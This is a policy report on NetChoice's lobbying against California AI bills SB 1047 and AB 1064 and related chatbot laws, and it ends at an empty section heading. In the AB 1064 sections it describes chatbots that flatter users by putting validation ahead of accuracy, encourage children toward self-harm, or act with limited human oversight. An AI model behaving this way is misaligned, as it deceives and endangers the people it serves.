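# NetChoice's lobbying against California AI bills, 2024–2025

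## What NetChoice is and how lobbying works in Sacramento

NetChoice is a trade association of internet companies based in Washington, D.C. In 2024 it signed a public letter asking California Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models, and Newsom vetoed it that September. In 2025 NetChoice asked him to veto five bills, including AB 1064, which would have restricted children's use of companion chatbots (AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user). Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, hours after he signed a narrower chatbot law, SB 243, as Newsday reported.

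### The association and its members

NetChoice began work in 2001 with the backing of online businesses that faced barriers to selling over the internet. Many of the early causes listed on its *About Us* page were commercial, such as bans on shipping wine across state lines and, later, sales taxes on online purchases. It also sued Maine over a law restricting how minors could use online services and won an injunction, and the state repealed the law in 2010. NetChoice's tax return gives 2010 as its year of formation, but that date probably refers to the present legal entity, since NetChoice described "over two decades" of work in a declaration filed with Maryland's legislature in 2023.

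NetChoice's stated mission has stayed much the same. *Request for Information on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (Hedger, 2025), a comment to the White House science office from NetChoice's director of policy, states the mission as making the internet safe for free enterprise and free expression. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) also includes the aim of minimising burdens on internet businesses.

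Most members are not AI companies. The Maryland declaration lists 34 members, including Airbnb, eBay, Etsy, Expedia and Lyft. But several of the largest members develop AI models or run chatbots, and had a direct interest in the California bills. Courthouse News named Amazon, Google, Meta, Snap and X as members in November 2024, and a year later MediaPost's *Tech Group Sues Virginia Over Law Limiting Teens' Social Media Use* still listed Google, Meta and Snap. The table gives the dates when public lists or reports show these companies as members.

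| Member | AI products in 2024–2025 | Shown as a member in |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova models, Alexa assistant | November 2024, January 2026 |
| Google | Gemini models and chatbot | November 2024, November 2025 |
| Meta | Llama models, Meta AI chatbot | November 2024, November 2025, January 2026 |
| Snap | My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat | November 2024, November 2025, January 2026 |
| X | Grok chatbot, built by its sister company xAI | November 2024, January 2026 |
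| OpenAI | GPT models, ChatGPT | January 2026 |

It is unclear when OpenAI joined NetChoice. It was a member by January 2026. Press reports from 2024 and 2025 don't name it as a member, but they list only some members, so OpenAI may already have belonged during the campaign against AB 1064. TikTok, which the 2023 declaration lists as a member, left in May 2024.

### Money

NetChoice is a business league under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code. It must publish an annual return, Form 990, but does not have to disclose who gave it money. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Netchoice* page, which covers returns up to 2023, and from Siviq, a website that reproduces the 2024 return.

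| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.2 million | $1.8 million |
| 2020 | $3.2 million | $2.5 million |
| 2021 | $14.6 million | $12.7 million |
| 2022 | $34.1 million | $31.6 million |
| 2023 | $15.3 million | $13.2 million |
| 2024 | $22.6 million | $21.5 million |

NetChoice's revenue more than quadrupled in 2021, when it sued Florida and Texas over their content moderation laws, and has swung widely since. Of the 2024 total, NetChoice classed $2.8 million as membership dues and $19.4 million as other contributions. The return does not show how much any one company paid, or whether a company gave money with a particular bill in mind.

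NetChoice had 12 employees in 2024 and outsourced most of its work. It paid $6.4 million in lobbying fees and $5.9 million in legal fees nationwide, which together made up 57% of its expenses. Its largest contractor was Plus Communications, a Virginia firm that received $3.8 million for lobbying services. None of these sums is broken down by state, so NetChoice's spending in Sacramento cannot be determined from them.

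NetChoice also gave about $2.4 million to 30 other advocacy groups in 2024. Issue One's *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts* highlighted the largest grant, $580,000 to Patriot Voices, a group founded by former senator Rick Santorum and his wife that opposed a federal bill on children's online safety. The grant made up more than three quarters of the group's income that year. Issue One, which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, objects that policymakers may mistake such groups for independent voices. This concern has limited relevance to California because only one of the 30 recipients, the Reason Foundation, is listed on the tax return with a California address, and it received $35,000.

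### Lobbyist and litigant

NetChoice lobbies against bills before they pass and often sues to block them afterwards. A federal court will let an association sue on its members' behalf if at least one member could have sued on its own, the case is related to the association's purpose, and the members need not take part individually. NetChoice relied on this rule when it challenged SB 976, a California law restricting personalised social media feeds for minors, on 12 November 2024. Newsom had signed the law less than two months before. The complaint lists Google, Meta, Nextdoor, Pinterest and X as companies the law would regulate, but NetChoice is the only plaintiff.

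By about July 2025, NetChoice's website advertised 17 ongoing lawsuits and 530 testimonies across the country. Its results in court have been mixed, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Files First Case Over Chicago’s Social Media Tax*. Even so, the lawsuits give legislators reason to expect a court challenge when NetChoice tells them that a bill violates the First Amendment.

### From committee to the governor's desk

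A California bill starts in the 80-member Assembly or the 40-member Senate, and the letters before its number, AB or SB, show which. That house's rules committee sends it to one or more policy committees, each of which holds a public hearing and votes. Outside groups' involvement is easiest to see in public records at this stage.

A trade group usually begins with a position letter. Before the hearing, committee staff write an analysis of the bill that lists the organisations that have registered support or opposition. Positions can be conditional. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of AB 2023, a 2026 chatbot bill, listed a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce as opposed unless the bill was amended, and three other organisations as in support if it was strengthened. A conditional position opens a negotiation, and a group that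 gets its amendment will often withdraw its opposition.

At the hearing, a committee typically takes a few minutes of testimony from one or two main witnesses on each side. Other people may then give only their name, organisation and position. CalMatters' *NetChoice* page, part of a state politics database, lists eight appearances for the association in 2023 and 2024 by Cameron Demetre, Shane Lavigne and Margaret Gladstein. Two of the bills they appeared on concerned AI: AB 331, on automated decision tools, in April 2023, and AB 3211, on labelling AI-generated content, in April 2024. None of the three lobbyists is on NetChoice's current staff list, which suggests that the association hires outside lobbyists for most of its lobbying.

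Much of the bargaining is over definitions, because they determine which companies a law covers. TechNet, another technology trade association, wrote to lawmakers on 1 July 2025 that the term "companion chatbot" in SB 243 was broad enough to include general-purpose AI models, according to PYMNTS's *California Advances Bill Regulating AI Companions Amid Concerns Over Mental Health Issues*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which has joined NetChoice in several lawsuits, made a similar argument in committee testimony. It asked legislators to narrow the bill rather than drop it.

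A bill that would cost the state money goes next to the house's appropriations committee. The committee places the more expensive bills on a "suspense file" and decides on them together in a rapid hearing without testimony, so lobbyists have to make their case beforehand in letters and private meetings. Outsiders also cannot speak when the full house votes. Before that vote, groups send members a floor alert, a short letter that urges a yes or no vote and often arrives in the last few days. An ordinary bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate.

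The bill then goes through the same steps in the second house. If that house amends it, the first house must vote on whether to accept the changes. A group that lost in the first house can therefore try to persuade the second house's committees, and the bill can still be amended shortly before final passage.

The governor may sign a bill, veto it, or let it become law without a signature. He normally has 12 days to act, but he has longer for the many bills that pass at the end of a session. The deadline for those bills was 30 September in 2024 and 13 October in 2025. During those weeks, trade groups send him letters asking him to veto bills. In September 2025, CCIA's Megan Stokes confirmed that her organisation would send one on AB 1064, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills*.

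A group asking for a veto, unlike one lobbying earlier in the process, needs to persuade only one official, the governor. The bill's supporters have no hearing at which to answer the request, and no committee analysis lists who wrote in, so the public often learns of a letter only because its sender publishes it. A veto is also close to final, because the Legislature needs two thirds of each house to override one and has not done so since about 1980.

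The three main bills ended as follows:

- **SB 1047**, on the safety of the most advanced AI models: passed in August 2024, vetoed on 29 September 2024.
- **AB 1064**, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, on children's use of companion chatbots: passed in September 2025, vetoed on 13 October 2025.
- **SB 243**, on safeguards that companion chatbot operators must provide: passed in September 2025, signed on 13 October 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites it as chapter 677 of that year's statutes.

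### Who registers and who reports

California regulates lobbying under the Political Reform Act, a 1974 law that also covers campaign money. The act treats the governor's decision to sign or veto a bill as legislative action, so paid contact with his office about a veto counts as lobbying, just as contact with a legislator does.

The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Rules* define a lobbyist as a person paid to communicate directly with state officials to influence their decisions for an employer or client. An employee who spends less than a third of their paid time in a month on such contact does not qualify, so a policy director who flies in from Washington for one hearing would not normally become a California lobbyist. A lobbying firm is a business paid to lobby state officials for clients. A lobbyist employer is any organisation that employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying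 firm.

The last definition covers two kinds of organisation with different duties. An organisation with its own staff lobbyist must register with the California Secretary of State and file quarterly reports. A client that only hires a lobbying firm must file the reports but does not register itself, because the firm registers and the client signs a form authorising it to act. The Secretary of State sets out the forms each must file.

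| Filer | Registers? | Quarterly report |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying firm | Yes | Form 625, plus Form 615 for each lobbyist |
| Employer with an in-house lobbyist | Yes | Form 635, plus Form 615 for each lobbyist |
| Client of a firm, with no in-house lobbyist | No | Form 635 |
| Organisation with no lobbyist or firm that spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state decisions | No | Form 645 |

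A lobbying firm uses Form 625 to name its lobbyists and to report, for each client, the fees and expenses the client paid and the bills and agency decisions the firm lobbied on. The client uses Form 635 to report the bills and agency decisions it lobbied on, its payments to each firm and to any lobbyists on its staff, and its other spending to influence state decisions. Both forms also cover campaign contributions and spending that benefits officials, such as meals. The same fee should appear on both forms, so a reader can check one against the other, but adding the two amounts would count the fee twice.

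Filers do not have to state on the forms whether they supported or opposed a bill, or divide their spending among the bills they list. If a client pays a firm one retainer and lists twenty bills, readers cannot tell from the report whether one bill took up most of the work.

The reports also arrive late. *Section 86117* of the Government Code (Justia, 2023) requires filers to report in the month after each quarter, with totals for the quarter and for the two-year session so far. The reports were public on Cal-Access, the Secretary of State's online database, but those covering the final weeks of the fight over SB 1047 were not due until 31 October 2024, a month after the veto. Work on AB 1064 in the first half of October 2025 did not have to be reported until the start of February 2026. A 2022 amendment provides for faster disclosure near the end of a session, within 48 hours of a payment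 of $5,000 or more to a lobbying firm, but it applies only to newly hired firms. The Legislature also made its start conditional, so it may not have been in force during either campaign.

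## The 2024 campaign against SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to require developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. He amended it heavily in mid-August after advice from industry, dropping a proposed regulatory division and a penalty for perjury, as Bustamante reported. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate then accepted the changes by 30 votes to 9. NetChoice's main recorded action against the bill was the joint letter asking for a veto, dated the day before the Assembly vote.

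### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed its main duties on developers of a "covered model", defined as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) an existing covered model would have become responsible for a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a bill analysis from June, put the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

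Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have required developers to get an annual outside audit from 2026 and to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it.

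Critical harm meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a serious enough crime to require intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
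- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere did not count.

Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence law, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Guide to SB 1047*. It requires people to take sensible precautions, not to prevent every harm. A court applying the bill would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

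The attorney general could have sued for damages, a court order or civil penalties. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation. For a model just above the cost threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

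SB 1047 would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the two computing thresholds by January 2027 and every year after. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the AI industry and one for the open-source community, would have had to approve the changes. The agency could not have changed the $100 million and $10 million cost thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

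### What NetChoice did

The eight signatories of the joint letter were the Bay Area Council, Chamber of Progress, Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice, the R Street Institute, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. R Street Institute's copy of the letter, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), is dated 27 August. The letter names no lead author. Chamber of Progress announced the letter in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024), where it said it had also raised concerns at hearings and throughout the amendment process.

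The California Senate Judiciary Committee's spring 2024 analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, and the Assembly privacy committee's June analysis both list Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association as opponents, but neither lists NetChoice. SB 1047 also does not appear in the NetChoice lobbying filings found so far.

By contrast, Bos's *Request for Veto* (2024), written on behalf of NetChoice alone, asked Newsom to reject SB 976, the bill on social media feeds that NetChoice later challenged in court. SB 1047 may have been a lower priority. NetChoice's members also had different interests in SB 1047. Google and Meta opposed it, while Elon Musk, the owner of X, cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). No public document shows whether these differences affected how hard NetChoice lobbied.

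NetChoice published its own undated article against the bill, *Flicking the Kill Switch on California's AI Leadership*. It argued that existing laws already covered many uses of AI, citing the prosecution of a man who had used a fake recording of President Biden's voice in robocalls. It also claimed that the shutdown requirement would end open-source AI development, because competitors could shut down a developer's work, and that regulators could switch off models that other businesses relied on.

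The final text does not support these claims about shutdowns. A developer had to be able to shut down only the models and copies it controlled, so the requirement did not cover copies that others had downloaded and were running. The bill gave competitors no power to order a shutdown, and the attorney general would have had to ask a court to order one. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed the scope of the "kill switch" among several provisions that opponents had misdescribed.

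NetChoice's argument about liability was stronger. The duty of reasonable care extended to modified versions of a covered model, including some fine-tuned by outsiders. A company that released a very large model openly would therefore have faced legal risk from changes it could not supervise.

### The letter's arguments

In the copy published by NetChoice (2024), the signers objected mainly that the bill regulated the development of models instead of punishing people who misused them. They quoted eight members of California's congressional delegation, who had written that developers could not completely control what users did. But the bill required only reasonable care, and it excluded harms that the developer's own work had not caused or materially enabled. Punishing the user would also help little where a model caused harm with limited human oversight, or where an attack had already killed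 many people.

Fine-tuning was a harder problem for Wiener's side. In June the Assembly privacy committee, which supported the bill, doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety when others might alter it using almost a third as much computing as its original training. OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 training examples were enough to begin changing a model's behaviour. The final bill eased this problem by replacing the June version's "reasonable assurance" standard with reasonable care, but it left courts to decide how much a developer should have anticipated.

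The signers called the harms "entirely theoretical" and wrote that nobody had misused a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can build on) to cause a mass-casualty event. That was true in August 2024, and Wiener did not claim otherwise. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that existing models did not yet have hazardous capabilities but that testing had shown warning signs for much larger ones. He argued for testing those larger models before release. The signers also quoted only the weapons part of the bill's definition of critical harm, leaving out cyberattacks and autonomous conduct.

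To support their claim, they quoted a ScienceDaily summary saying that language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, and so pose no existential threat. The summary described *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), by Sheng Lu, Irina Bigoulaeva and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Bath. The paper reports more than 1,000 experiments on models with up to 175 billion parameters, run to test whether abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models are really new. It concludes that the models were mostly drawing on examples or instructions in the prompt, together with memory and knowledge of language.

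That result is about whether a model might develop dangerous skills unprompted. It does not rule out a person using a model to plan an attack, because that person would supply the instructions. The team did not test whether models could help with weapons or hacking, and Iryna Gurevych, one of its leaders, cautioned that the results did not mean AI posed no threat at all. The study therefore does not support the signers' conclusion about SB 1047.

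As of December 2026, there was no publicly known mass-casualty event caused with a foundation model's help, so the signers' narrow statement still held. However, attackers were using AI agents in cyberattacks on real targets, a capability that had concerned Wiener. No publicly documented attack is known to have met the bill's threshold of mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

The signers argued that nobody could determine an "average market price" for cloud computing, because large customers negotiate their own terms and discounts, and that developers would therefore be "subject to regulatory whim". The bill let the developer make the estimate, provided it was reasonable, and the agency could not change the $100 million threshold. Most developers would have been too far from that threshold for the exact price to matter, but one close to it could still have ended up arguing with the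 attorney general over whether its estimate was reasonable. The objection applies more strongly to the penalties, which also depended on average cloud prices but did not defer to the developer's assessment.

The letter predicted stagnation but gave no estimate of compliance costs or lost investment. It cited an analysis by Context Fund, one of the signatories, for its claim that many California technologists opposed the bill. In the Senate analysis, Wiener replied to similar criticism that the bill covered only a handful of developers, gave the vast majority of AI startups no new duties, and followed the industry's own best practices. Amazon, Google and Meta, all NetChoice members, had promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models for security risks before release, but a legal duty enforced with penalties would have been a heavier burden than a voluntary promise.

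The signers did not say which requirements they thought went beyond the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Their claim was defensible for the shutdown capability and the annual outside audit, neither of which the EU requires of developers of the largest general-purpose models. But the EU law covers more. Its threshold for stricter rules on such models is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, and it also regulates many specific uses of AI, such as hiring.

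CalCompute was a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The signers complained that amendments had reduced it to a feasibility study, and they were largely right. The June version of the bill required the Department of Technology to create the cluster. Under the final version, a consortium would produce a framework and a cost analysis, and only if the Legislature provided money. The change weakened Wiener's claim that the bill would help smaller developers, although it did not add to anyone's regulatory burden.

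### Newsom's veto message

The table compares the letter with the reasons given by Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*.

| The signers' argument | Newsom's response |
|---|---|
| The bill should target misuse, not development | Partly agreed: he wanted rules to consider where and how a system is used, but also said developers must adopt safety protocols |
| The harms are theoretical | Rejected: California could not wait for a catastrophe, though rules should rest on evidence |
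| The cloud-price threshold is unworkable | Did not discuss pricing; objected to using cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate |
| The bill would damage innovation | Partly agreed: he warned that it might curtail beneficial innovation |
| It would follow or exceed European regulation | Did not address |
| CalCompute had become only a study | Did not address |

Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had made this argument, but the joint letter NetChoice signed had not. The coalition told the Senate Judiciary Committee in the spring that small models could present greater risks than large ones, and by June it was also objecting that the bill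 regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. Newsom's reasoning was closer to the Chamber's than to the letter's, which makes the letter a less likely source of his reasons but does not prove that the Chamber persuaded him.

The objection about small models also supports wider regulation, which the signers did not want. Newsom wrote that severe consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable", and that California might need to act alone if Congress did not. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had written to him opposing the bill, welcomed the veto but said the federal government should handle the issue, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

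The letter was one of many appeals to the governor. More than 125 entertainers and filmmakers urged him to sign the bill, while Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song calling for a veto, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

### SB 53, the bill that followed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend a policy for the most advanced models. The group's June 2025 report, quoted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), found growing evidence for risks such as AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. Wiener drew on the report for SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

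In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The table lists the main differences.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million |
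| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
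| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Changing the thresholds | By agency regulation | By the Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

SB 53 also kept whistleblower protections and the plan for a CalCompute framework, but it dropped the provisions that the signers had attacked most directly. Developers can largely decide how to manage catastrophic risks, as long as they publish their approach and follow it. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explained that the law also does not make developers liable for what others do with their models. But the law still singles out developers by computing power, despite Newsom's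 earlier objection, and targets the same kinds of harm that the signers had dismissed as theoretical.

NetChoice does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 53. The Senate floor analysis lists eight opponents, verified on 9 September 2025, and NetChoice is not among them. NetChoice's *One Big Beautiful Veto Request Letter* (2025) also omits the bill. NetChoice sent that letter on the day Newsom signed SB 53, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech groups press Newsom to veto more AI and social media bills* (2025), so it may have considered the matter settled. Two other signatories of the 2024 letter, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed SB 53.

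## The 2025 campaign against AB 1064 and other bills

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064 in February 2025. Two lawsuits featured heavily in the debate. In them, the families of Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, and Adam Raine, aged 16, alleged that chatbots from Character.AI and OpenAI had contributed to the boys' suicides. NetChoice's main public action against AB 1064 was a veto request dated 29 September, about two weeks after the Legislature passed the bill.

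### How AB 1064 changed

The first version of AB 1064 would have created a state board to classify AI products for children by risk, according to CalMatters' page on the bill. The Assembly removed the board before passing the bill 59 to 12 on 2 June.

The version of AB 1064 that the Senate Judiciary Committee heard on 15 July would have regulated "covered products", which the committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) divided into two groups. The first was companion chatbots that could foreseeably attempt therapy, cause a harmful emotional attachment or manipulate a child into harmful behaviour. The second was AI systems that collected children's biometric data, gave them social scores, assessed their emotions or scraped images of their faces. The bill would have barred developers from making these products for children and required them to take reasonable steps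 to keep children away from those made for adults. It would also have restricted using children's personal information to train covered products.

Bauer-Kahan agreed in July to drop some of the training rules. Amendments on 5 September then removed the rest, along with the whistleblower protections and every covered product except companion chatbots, as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) explained. The enrolled bill, the final text sent to Newsom, appears in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), part of a database of AI laws. It barred an operator from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 "unless the companion chatbot is not foreseeably capable of any of the following":

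- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help;
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law;
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions;
- putting validation of the user's beliefs, preferences or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety;
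- putting engagement ahead of the safeguards against the other five.

A chatbot counted as a companion only if it simulated a sustained humanlike relationship by remembering past sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation, and a child who suffered actual harm could have sued.

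The September amendments narrowed the bill to far fewer products but set a demanding test for those that remained. An operator that had taken every reasonable precaution could still have broken the law if it could foresee that its chatbot would sometimes fail. The bill's findings stated that safeguards become less effective in long conversations, which would have made it hard to argue that such a failure was unforeseeable. The Senate passed this version 31 to 6, and the Assembly accepted it 60 to 8.

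### NetChoice's part in the two chatbot bills

NetChoice is not listed among AB 1064's opponents in four legislative analyses: the Assembly Judiciary Committee's in the spring, the Senate Judiciary Committee's in July, and two by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, with positions verified on 29 August and 8 September. The last three list the same six opponents: CalBroadband, the California Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress, the Civil Justice Association of California, CCIA and TechNet.

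CCIA also led a joint veto request on 19 September, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025). All of those six organisations except Chamber of Progress signed it, but NetChoice did not. All the hearing appearances that CalMatters lists for NetChoice predate the bill.

NetChoice may still have lobbied legislators in private. In its press release on the veto request, NetChoice wrote that it had "repeatedly warned California lawmakers" of its concerns, but did not say when or about which bills.

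Other groups campaigned more visibly. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that the American Innovators Network, a startup coalition led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator, spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 online ads about California politics. More than two dozen of the ads attacked AB 1064. TechNet spent about $10,000 on ads against the bill.

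Several trade groups came to prefer Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 to AB 1064. SB 243 required chatbot operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, to remind minors every three hours that they were talking to a machine, and to take "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit content. Late amendments removed outside audits and added exemptions for products such as video games. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, withdrew its support for SB 243, while CCIA and Chamber of Progress praised it. TechNet still had concerns, and the American Innovators Network asked Newsom to veto both bills.

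NetChoice took no known public position on SB 243. Lima-Strong's account of the lobbying does not mention the association, and NetChoice's veto request did not include the bill. NetChoice may have left it out because it accepted SB 243 as the milder alternative, or only because it expected Newsom to sign. Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that Padilla's office had consulted the governor's office on recent amendments.

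### The case against AB 1064

*One Big Beautiful Veto Request* (Lilly, 2025), a five-page letter by NetChoice's deputy director of state and federal affairs, covered five bills and devoted about two paragraphs to AB 1064 alone. It presented AB 1064 and SB 7, a bill on AI in the workplace, as "more of the same" after SB 1047.

Lilly called the harms in AB 1064 "so nebulous" that many companies would stop offering AI products to children. Most of the listed harms, however, were fairly specific, such as sexually explicit interactions and encouragement of self-harm. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis written before the final vote, called the six items a "closed list" of the worst behaviours. It was less clear how often a chatbot would have to fail before it was "foreseeably capable" of harm. Lilly did not raise this problem, but CCIA's coalition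 argued that a general-purpose model could foreseeably give a child weight-loss advice without knowing that the child had an eating disorder.

Lilly also predicted that children would lose tools for education, mental health and violence prevention. Bauer-Kahan answered this kind of criticism on her Assembly office's page about the bill, *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, saying that AB 1064 was "not going after these learning benefits". She was largely right about tutoring software, because the final definition would have excluded a tutor that never asked unprompted questions about feelings. But Assembly analysts wrote that the definition included general-purpose chatbots that simulated a lasting relationship, and they gave the version of ChatGPT that Raine had used as an example. A student who relied on such a chatbot for homework could have lost access to it. The bill directly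 targeted automated therapy, which it would have allowed only under a professional's supervision.

Lilly also argued that AB 1064 could make children less safe, because if companies designed chatbots only for adults, children would still find ways to use them and would have fewer protections. This is plausible where children can easily lie about their age. But from January 2027, an operator would have had to reasonably determine that a user was an adult before treating them as one, so it could not have just labelled its product adults-only and ignored who used it. Until then, the bill would have applied only where the operator actually knew that a user was a child, which left a larger gap.

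The constitutional argument rested on a misquotation. Lilly wrote that AB 1064 banned companion chatbots for minors unless they could "prioritize factual accuracy", and that the state would therefore decide what was true. The enrolled bill does not contain that phrase. It prohibited chatbots that were foreseeably capable of "prioritizing validation" of a user's beliefs, preferences or desires "over factual accuracy or the child's safety". The provision targeted sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users. A chatbot could have declined to answer a question, or explained several religious views, without violating it.

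Still, Lilly's concern about matters of faith had some basis, because a court applying the provision would sometimes have had to decide what was accurate. CCIA's coalition asked what a chatbot should say to a seven-year-old who wants to know whether Santa Claus is real, or to a child whose parent is dying. A kind answer to either child might put the child's wishes ahead of the facts.

In the spring, the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysts thought AB 1064 would probably survive a First Amendment challenge because it regulated how AI systems were designed and used, not the ideas they expressed, though they added that a court might disagree. They were analyzing an early version with a standards board and risk ratings. The list in the enrolled bill dealt more directly with what a chatbot says to a child, so their reasoning gives weaker support for that version.

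Supporters mainly emphasized the harm already done. Bauer-Kahan told Lima-Strong that chatbots for children should be "safe by design". James Steyer, Common Sense Media's chief executive, said in the group's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025) that the bill would protect children "without sacrificing innovation". The group's research had found that nearly three quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions and over half used them regularly. These figures show how many children the bill could have affected, but they are not evidence against the argument that companies would withdraw useful products along with dangerous ones.

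Neither side offered good evidence of how companies would have responded. Lilly gave no estimate for AB 1064. CCIA estimated in its letter that the state could lose up to $40 billion a year in tax revenue, but only if California missed out on most of AI's economic benefits, which a bill about companion chatbots for minors was very unlikely to cause. CCIA also gave a lower figure of $44 million a year, which assumed that companies would move 2,000 jobs out of the state, but offered no evidence that they would.

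### The other four bills

Newsom vetoed three of the five bills in NetChoice's letter and signed the other two. The reasons in the table come from his AB 1064 veto message and Mithani's *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025* (2025).

| Bill | What it would do | NetChoice's main objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1064 | Restrict companion chatbots for children | Vague harms; government judgments about truth | Vetoed: might amount to a ban for minors |
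| SB 7 | Make employers disclose automated decisions about workers | Cost and unclear duties | Vetoed: too broad, and state privacy rules were already on the way |
| SB 771 | Make social media companies liable for their part in civil rights violations | Penalties for lawful speech | Vetoed: premature |
| AB 56 | Require mental health warnings on social media for young users | Forces platforms to speak for the state | Signed |
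| AB 1043 | Make app stores ask users' ages and pass an age bracket to apps | Privacy and free speech | Signed |

Lilly wrote in a letter that SB 7 would cost California businesses between $524 million and $1 billion a year, and named the source of the estimate only in a footnote. The estimate came from the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and published the figure on 23 June 2025, before the bill's final passage.

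NetChoice asked for a veto of AB 1043 even though, according to Mithani, its members Google and Meta backed the bill's approach. Lilly acknowledged that the bill's author had tried to meet earlier objections, but argued that app stores would still have to collect and store detailed personal data. Under the law, users report their own age, which requires less data than checking identity documents.

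In the letter, Lilly objected to AB 56 and SB 771 on free speech grounds. Lilly argued that platforms should not have to publish warnings against their own lawful content, and that SB 771 might create liability even for reporting on hate crimes.

### Newsom's reasons for the AB 1064 veto

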